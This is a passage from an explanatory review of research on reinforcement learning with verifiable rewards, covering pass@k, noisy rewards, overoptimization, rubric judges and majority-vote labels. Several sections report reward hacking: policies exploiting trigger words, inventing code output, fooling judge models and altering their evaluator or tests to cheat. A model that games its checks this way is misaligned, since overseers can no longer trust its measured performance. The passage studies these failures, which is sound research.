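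The result also depends on the judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each attempt and checked some difficult cases by hand, but it still made mistakes. The lead was less clear on easier maths sets, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of Yue and colleagues' findings. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program will rarely pass every test. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found at least one sound derivation for five of the six clear cases. But six problems are too few to determine how much guessing inflates pass@k in general.

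### What the 2026 experiments add

Later experiments found both gains and losses in pass@1,024. In most of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, training raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered pass@1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training a Qwen model on mathematics raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contest problems, adding 5,000 coding problems to the training mixture reversed the direction of the change in pass@1,024.

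Cheng and colleagues suggest that training changes which strategies a model prefers. They sorted solutions to 240 questions by method and found that the trained Qwen model used fewer methods per question, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24. The model may lose the ability to solve test problems that need a neglected method, but may often solve problems it rarely solved before if they need a method that training favored.

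About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster binary search. The base model may still use such methods occasionally, since a method it used 5% of the time would be absent from all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

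*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a fall in average pass@256 can hide real gains. Once a problem has produced a correct attempt, more training on it barely helps pass@256 and may hurt it by making the policy less varied. So the researchers tracked problems the base model had failed to solve, and some became solvable during training. Part of this may be luck, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would fail 256 times in a row 60% of the time. But restricting updates to problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Training on problems that are already partly solved may therefore cause much of the loss.

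The stage at which reinforcement learning begins also affects the results. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained the same partly pretrained model in two ways and tested both versions on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly. When the model was first trained to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

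The type of task also matters. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared 15 training recipes on logic puzzles. On deductive puzzles, every recipe beat the starting model at every k up to 128. On inductive puzzles, where the model has to find a rule from examples, the starting model had nearly caught up by k = 128. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar narrowing when models answered factual questions from memory. The trained models led clearly up to 64 attempts, but the gap shrank as k approached 256. Its explanation is that training made facts the model already held easier to recall.

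The strongest evidence that training improves reliability more than it adds new ability comes from Yang (2026). *What Outcome RL Buys* compares 20 publicly released models with their starting versions and splits each change in accuracy into three parts. *Finishing* comes from giving an answer before the token limit, since an unfinished attempt scores zero. *Reliability* comes from getting more of the finished attempts right. *Reach* comes from problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases, so that luck tends to cancel out.

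With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Extra tokens could often replace the training. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. This makes it less surprising that R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled its token limit.

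In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting model already finished nearly every attempt within the limit its developers used in training. All 16 trained models became more reliable on physics problems, by about 3 points on average. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. After more attempts or a close reading, only 3.5% of them still counted as solved only by a trained model.

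However, Yang's study covers a special case. All 20 starting models already reasoned at length, and distillation had widened the range of problems they could solve. They had less to gain from reinforcement learning than the model R1-Zero was trained from, which had only been pretrained.

Reliability is harder to distinguish from ability on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, any error causes failure, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It would complete the task about twice in ten billion attempts. If training raised its success rate on each step to 99%, it would complete the task 37% of the time. This would look like a new skill under pass@k, because no feasible number of attempts would reveal the earlier model's ability, even though that model could already do every step. Results on short maths problems with one final answer may therefore understate the benefit of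 greater reliability.

### Small models and familiar questions

Most of these experiments used models that a university can afford to train. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, few went beyond 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Results from one model family may not hold for another. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same maths problems, pass@1,024 on the 2025 AIME rose for one and fell for the other. OpenAI's research proofs come from much more capable systems, but outsiders cannot sample their base models to see what reinforcement learning added.

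Small details of a test can also raise scores in ways that look like progress in reasoning. Gupta and Joshi note that changing how a program extracts the final answer can shift scores on MATH, a popular set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. A base model that has not learned the expected format will therefore look weaker than it is. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, split between two papers, so solving one more raises a year's score by more than 3 points.

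Some models may also have seen the test questions before. Researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a common starting point for these experiments, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. It reproduced the rest of the problem 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. A model that has memorized a problem may also have memorized its solution, and training could then raise its score by making recall more reliable. The same Qwen model improved by 21 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, so a higher score on that test is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier.

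## Experiments: training on deliberately or naturally faulty rewards

A direct way to test verifier's law is to keep the model and the problems the same and make the reward worse. If clear rewards cause fast progress, faulty ones should slow it. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that faulty rewards usually do slow progress. The damage depends less on how often the reward is wrong than on whether the policy can learn to cause the errors.

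### Random errors

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them. On a reversed problem, every correct attempt earned 0 and every incorrect one earned 1. Accurate rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score from 4.82% to a peak of 75.85%, and the model still reached 72.02% with 40% of problems reversed. With 50% reversed, where J is zero, it failed to learn.

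However, much of that rise may have little to do with learning mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a different set-up and measured the same base model at 41.6% before any training. Lv and colleagues also tried rewarding phrases such as "let me check", regardless of the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. If rewarding phrases can achieve nearly as much as using an answer key, this test is a poor way to measure what an accurate reward adds.

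Tolerance for faulty rewards also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed on 30% of the problems, even though J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker reasoning ability from pretraining.

The coding experiment by Rad and colleagues is more informative, because random rewards hardly helped. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,410 steps under each condition and averaged five runs. The model's initial success rate was 12.8%.

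| J | Incorrect programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Final success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

This is some of the best evidence for the law, since only the reward changed and progress shrank steadily as the reward got worse. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, as theory predicts for a policy that usually fails. The experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up, because they stopped after two passes through the data.

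The harm from reward errors also depends on whether they affect single attempts or whole groups. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups kept the best score within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing them for 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had expected errors on individual attempts to do less harm.

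Under GRPO, reversing a whole group's rewards may have a different effect from reversing each reward independently. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, reversing the whole group gives every attempt a 1, so the advantages are still zero. Reversing each reward with a 10% chance creates at least one false success 57% of the time, and a lone false success gets the largest possible advantage. Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older method that does not compare attempts within a group, so their results might differ from those under GRPO.

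A wrong answer key is more harmful than random reversals because it rewards the same mistake every time the problem comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered the average score on five maths tests by 1.5 points when 10% of keys were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were.

Earlier work had found that training with "100% incorrect" answer keys lowered performance by only about 5%. In a post about Zhu and Kang's work, the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) explains that many of those keys were actually right. Truly wrong keys reduced the gains from training but did not eliminate them, so some of the gains did not depend on rewarding correct answers.

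### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied exploitable errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated new sums throughout training, so the model could not have memorized the answers. These are the results for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, which started at about 20%:

| Verifier | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6% |
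| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of incorrect answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

The two trigger words had different effects because the model learned the behaviour that usually goes with each word. After "Certainly", it worked through the sum normally. With "python", it wrote code that it could not run and then made up the output.

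To measure this difference, the researchers defined a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They score attempts with an accurate verifier, compute the advantages, and average them over the attempts that contain the trigger. A positive value means that those attempts are right more often than their siblings. They then ran the experiment with 51 three-word phrases, including these four:

| Phrase | Share of attempts at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
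|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Triggers that were correlated with good work led to a plateau, because learning stopped once nearly every attempt contained them. Triggers that were correlated with bad work caused a collapse if they were common at the start. If they were rarer, the policy tended to learn to solve the sums first, and the triggers disappeared.

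When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with an accurate verifier. Gupta and Joshi say that the conditional advantage was too low for the model to exploit it. But that measure depends only on whether answers are truly correct, so it does not change with how often "python" earns the reward.

The difference in expected reward is a better explanation. A trigger that always works earns 1 point, and solving the sums honestly can't earn more. A trigger that works half the time earns about 0.5 if the answers are nearly always wrong, so a policy that solves more than half the sums does better without it. The Qwen model could probably reach that level quickly, since it already solved 53.3% before training when the researchers made its sampling less random. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, the model had to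 solve more of the sums to do better without it. That run headed towards collapse and began to recover only after about 100 steps.

A verifier with a lower error rate can make training worse. Egashira and colleagues restricted the verifier that accepted near misses to accept only those on one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but final accuracy was lower, probably because one-sided errors push the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

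With an accurate verifier on one step in ten, a policy that otherwise plateaued improved after a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required accurate verification on half the steps. The policy usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work, because by then only the accurate steps gave it a learning signal.

The same pattern appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters. A smaller model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" in training, so the trigger had no effect on it.

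Policies also find reward errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a stock opening could fool the judge model, and 94% of the policy's outputs became that opening. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a third case, the policy could alter the program that evaluated it, and it ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

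Khalifa and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a chance to tamper with their tests, and only two learned to do it through reinforcement learning alone. They also trained six models to imitate example solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating, before reinforcement learning. Two of the six then began cheating within 100 steps, and their true success rates collapsed.

### How often real verifiers err

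When answer checkers that follow fixed rules make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the maths answers these checkers accept are right, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct ones. On general science questions, the share of correct answers accepted falls to between 35% and 58%. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these had failed because of language, formatting or notation. Results also depend on the checker's settings. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers.

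Test suites more often accept wrong programs. HumanEval is a widely used set of programming problems, and when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, a program that searched for weaknesses found a known-wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. Because the program was looking for such repairs, the error rate on ordinary attempts may be much lower. Of the tests that language models wrote to fix such gaps, 61.9% had the opposite fault and rejected the reference solution.

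Verifiers that are themselves neural networks vary in direction, though they tend to accept too much:

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

These rates come from fixed collections of answers, whereas a policy's answers keep changing during training. One verifier without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

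Fixing natural errors has produced smaller gains than the trigger experiments might suggest. Accepting correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected raised average accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%. Using xVerify, a far more accurate answer checker, as the reward improved on a standard checker by only 0.8 points. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20 points, and the policy did not exploit them increasingly over 800 steps. Maths checkers were already fairly accurate, which left little room for improvement. Replacing a poor verifier can matter more. In a coding experiment by Plesner and colleagues, the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

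### Overoptimizing a learned reward

A reward model's errors tend to do more damage the longer a policy trains on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained proxy reward models to predict the gold model's preferences. As they optimized a policy against a proxy, the policy's gold score rose and then fell, even though its proxy score kept rising.

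For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. Both depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 1/3, the curve has this shape:

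| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.15 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 2.46 |
| 144 | 12 | 2.06 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.03 |

The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone once d is e (about 2.7) times as large. In practice developers can't see the gold score, so they have to guess when to stop. This helps explain why DeepSeek trained only briefly on a learned reward but for thousands of steps on answer checks. A clear reward can therefore speed up progress partly by letting developers train for longer.

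A drift penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score there. Larger policies started with better scores and gained less, but they peaked at about the same KL divergence as smaller ones.

Some later methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these policies also get worse with too much optimization. The same formula fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the policies' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

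Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the scaling law. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It held for best-of-N selection and for a related method that reweights a policy's outputs by their reward. In all these experiments, an AI model provided the judgements instead of people, so the curves describe how a policy departs from that model's judgement, which may differ from people's.

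Lv and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with reward models of different accuracy on open-ended requests for help, then had GPT-4o compare the results on 200 requests. The policy trained with the 85% accurate reward model beat the one trained with the 75% accurate model by a net 4 percentage points, and the one trained with the 65% accurate model by a net 25 points. But the least accurate reward model's scores also varied much less, with a variance of 0.067 compared with 0.194 for the most accurate. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts that this alone would slow training, so accuracy may explain only part of the difference.

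### Why random rewards sometimes work

The result hardest to reconcile with verifier's law comes from Shao and colleagues, who rewarded attempts at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards, even though random rewards have J = 0 and should not improve the policy on average. Rewarding only particular wrong answers added 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in the requested box added 13.8. These faulty rewards seldom helped Llama or OLMo models, and some models got worse. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gain from random rewards.

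*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20% without passing 100%, so the limit never blocks an increase, but it does block some decreases. Random increases and decreases would otherwise cancel out, so the limit shifts training towards whatever the model already tends to do.

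Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python code in its reasoning, without running it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it did not. Training with random and other faulty rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% or more. Prompts that encouraged code also improved accuracy. Lambert, a co-author, concludes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of what training does for these models is make them use code more.

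But the switch to code can't explain the whole gain. If each style kept its original accuracy, moving from 65% code to 100% would raise overall accuracy from 49.4% to 60.9%, which is 11.5 of the 21.4 points gained. The model must also have become more accurate within at least one of the styles. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also dispute the mechanism. They found that the bias makes a policy's outputs less varied, but that reducing variety is not enough to improve accuracy. Gupta and Joshi add that, in this analysis, the bias is too small to provide a learning signal.

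The same Qwen model could complete many MATH-500 problems from their opening words, so training may have made it recall answers it had already seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that faulty rewards switch Qwen2.5 models from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. This can be tested on new problems. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark free of contamination. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

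Memorization does not easily explain gains on uncontaminated tasks. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards improved both Qwen and Llama models on some tasks that suited them. It concludes that the match between a model's existing abilities and the task matters more than contamination alone.

**Ability that the starting test missed.** A model may know how to solve problems but often fail to do so when asked, and almost any training might fix this. Chen and colleagues favor an explanation based on model strength, and report gains outside the Qwen family. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* found that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training, which is evidence that the starting score was too low.

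*Probe with Participation Trophies* trained a version of OLMo-2 on prompts that paired an instruction to solve a maths problem with random tokens instead of a problem, and rewarded its responses by coin toss. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was very different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The training contained no real problems, so the model could not have learned their answers from it. However, 68.5% is the best run's result, and choosing that run requires information about correctness that the rewards did not contain.

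These explanations are compatible, and their relative importance may vary between models. In a February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues wrote that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The relevant comparison for verifier's law is between correct and random rewards, whose results differ by only 7.7 points on MATH-500. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, however, the coin toss produced only 0.6 of the 8 points.

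## Experiments: building rewards for tasks without an answer key

Many questions have definite answers that a simple program can't check. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) cites a finding that only about 60% of maths problems, and about 45% of complex questions from many fields, have a single numerical answer that fixed rules can verify. For other tasks, developers have to build a reward from something else, such as a list of criteria or the policy's own answers. If such rewards worked as well as an answer key, the advantage of mathematics and code would be temporary.

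### Rubrics scored by a judge model

A rubric replaces one vague question, whether a response is good, with several narrower ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a language model to write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, working from a reference answer. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) decides which criteria a response meets. The reward is

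total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

An ordinary answer check is the special case with one criterion.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose one response works through the formula, cites the patient's blood values, calls the condition severe and recommends all 780. Another recommends 150 and explains the risk but shows no calculation. The table applies the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used. The lenient judge counts a criterion as met even when a response only half meets it.

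| Criterion | Weight | 780 units, strict judge | 780 units, lenient judge | 150 units, either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose for safety | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
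| Says the condition is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Reward** | | **0.32** | **0.51** | **0.49** |

With the lenient judge, training would favor the dangerous response.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In the comparison below, the judge gave each response one overall score out of ten, which had worked better than adding up the weights of individual criteria.

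| What the judge's score was based on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference answer adds about 8 points, as does a reference answer alone, while a rubric written from a reference answer adds 12. So a language model can write a useful rubric unaided, but it writes a better one when given a reference answer.

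These scores may overstate the method's benefit, because HealthBench also relies on a judge model, and Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing. The policy may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. But rubrics also helped on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key. Accuracy there was up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than after training on scores the judge gave without a rubric.

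### Bad judges and bad rubrics

A rubric reward can fail because the judge applies the criteria wrongly or because the criteria leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these faults by training the same policy on the same rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then reviewed the judges' decisions. Among criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint, a credit counted as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

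Under the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Before training, only about 10% of the weak judge's decisions on medical criteria were wrongly favorable, so an early audit would again have missed most of the danger. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and then lost a quarter of its gain, while with the stronger judge it was still rising when training ended.

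The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was the one in the table, where a criterion has two requirements and the judge accepts a response that meets only one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same.

Using a stronger judge did not correct the flaws in the rubrics. With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

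This probably happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and only about 9% for avoiding something. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might be false or bloated. Over training, the policy's responses became much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. This is the problem of omitted attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyzed.

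Adding a few negative criteria may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%, possibly because a language model had written them and they were too generic to catch real mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether better negative criteria would help. They also trained each configuration only once, and their panel consisted of AI models that may miss the same mistakes as the judges.

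### Using the majority answer as the key

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used no reference answers. The model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and attempts that match the label earn a reward of 1. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the 2024 AIME questions, and its accuracy on those same questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

At the start of training, 63% of the labels were wrong, yet 92% of the rewards were right. For example, suppose the correct answer is 25, and ten attempts give 40 twice, 25 once and seven other numbers once each. The label is 40, the most common answer. The two 40s wrongly earn 1 and the 25 wrongly earns 0, but the other seven attempts are incorrect and rightly earn 0, so seven of the ten rewards are right. The Qwen model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and its most common answers made up only 16.6% of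 the total, so few wrong attempts matched a wrong label.

That 92% consists largely of wrong attempts that received no reward, so it overstates how useful the rewards were. In the example, the correct attempt receives 0 and the incorrect ones receive 2/9 on average, so J is −0.22. J is 1 when the majority is right, as with a perfect answer key, and negative when the majority is wrong but some attempt is right. The useful signal at the start therefore came from the 37% of problems with correct labels, while the others pushed the policy towards particular wrong answers.

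Some of the improvement probably had other causes. Gupta and Joshi warn that the 2024 AIME may have been in the training data of Qwen2.5-Math models, and Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 4.6% to 10.0% on it. Shorter responses may also have helped. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's responses shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624 while its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the earlier responses may have been cut off.

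### Why voting eventually fails

Majority voting strengthens whatever answer the policy already prefers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if the policy gives the majority answer with probability p, training on that label until the policy stops changing would raise the probability to

p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the drift penalty. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three such rounds. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct.

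To test this, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as training on the true answers, or better. Then the model's attempts increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy fell. Changing the training settings only delayed the decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewards based on the model's confidence also failed, some by encouraging very short answers and others by encouraging repetition.

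Training on 128 or fewer problems for 600 steps did not cause a collapse, while training on 512 or more did. He and colleagues think a small set changes the policy too little to damage its general reasoning. This fits the success of *TTRL*, which trained on small test sets. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and the policy still improved on other competition problems. Correct labels can't explain that improvement, so the training may have brought out ability the model already had, as with random rewards.

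Average accuracy can also rise while some problems become unsolvable. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of three models in which voting made 21.6% of problems unsolvable and only 0.7% newly solvable, although single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found similar losses on competition problems and attributed them to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority answers.

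### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Sometimes developers have a reference answer but no reliable way to compare it with the policy's answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the comparison. The policy writes its reasoning, a program appends the reference answer, and the reward is the probability the policy assigns to that answer given the reasoning.

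If only one string of characters is correct, the probability reward has the same average effect as exact matching. Suppose that, after some reasoning, the policy would write the correct answer 70% of the time. Exact matching would give that reasoning a reward of 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 in the rest, averaging 0.7, while the probability reward would be 0.7 every time. The probability reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to write, and Zhou and colleagues prove that its updates are never noisier than those from exact matching.

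Both methods also give no credit for correct answers worded differently from the reference. Suppose the reference answer is "8/5", and the policy would write "8/5" 30% of the time and "1.6" 60% of the time. It would be right 90% of the time but earn a reward of only 0.3. Training would then favor reasoning that leads to the expected wording over equally good reasoning that leads to a paraphrase.

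Longer answers make this worse, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of only 12%. A related method, RLPR, uses the average token probability instead, which would be 90% here. According to Gupta and Joshi, RLPR's score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 69% for a verifier model and 61% for fixed rules. They add that probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

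In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Its accuracy rose from 33.3% to 46.9%, almost the same as the 47.0% it reached when a specialized language model checked the answers. But the gains varied widely between subjects. Accuracy rose from 38.9% to 64.1% in mathematics and only from 17.3% to 20.0% in law. The gap between the two subjects was similar when the specialized model checked the answers.

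### Self-distillation

Each of these rewards gives a whole attempt one number, whereas self-distillation gives a separate signal for every token. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay about the AI companies' research bets, explains the idea. One copy of a model acts as the teacher and another copy as the student. Only the teacher has extra context, such as feedback on earlier attempts or the record of a long working session. The student writes an attempt, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's.

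For example, a student might give "<" a probability of 60% and write it where the program should have "<=". A teacher that has seen the failed test might give "<" a probability of 5%. Training would make "<" much less likely there and barely change the probabilities of tokens on which the student and teacher agree.

Self-distillation needs no verifier, but the teacher has to interpret its context correctly. If it misreads an error message, the student learns the misreading. The extra context is also the only new information, because everything else in the teacher's predictions comes from what the model already knew. According to the essay, the teacher's predictions are also of little use after the student makes a mistake, because the rest of the attempt builds on that mistake and follows a path the teacher would never have taken. One proposed remedy is for the teacher to rewrite the attempt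 from the mistake onward.

The essay argues for the method but does not test it. Mahmoud and colleagues provide some indirect evidence in their rubric experiments. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same responses were under the policy without the rubric. This gap is similar to the one between teacher and student. In all four training runs, the gap narrowed as the panel's scores rose, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it stopped narrowing at about the time the policy stopped improving. Mahmoud and colleagues propose using the gap to decide when to end training. But they did not train the policy to close it, so the correlation doesn't show that doing so would improve the responses.

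### How far a little outside checking goes

Majority voting fails because nothing independent of the policy tests the label. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds such a test for maths problems. A majority vote still picks the answer, but a pipeline then translates that answer into a formal statement and searches for a proof that Lean accepts. If it finds one, the attempts with that answer receive a reward of 1. Each group of attempts needs only one check, however many different answers it contains.

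If the pipeline finds no proof, the method penalizes the majority answer and favors the more popular of the remaining answers. Rewarding the majority could reinforce an error, and giving every attempt zero would teach the policy nothing. However, the method can penalize a correct answer if the pipeline fails to translate or prove it.

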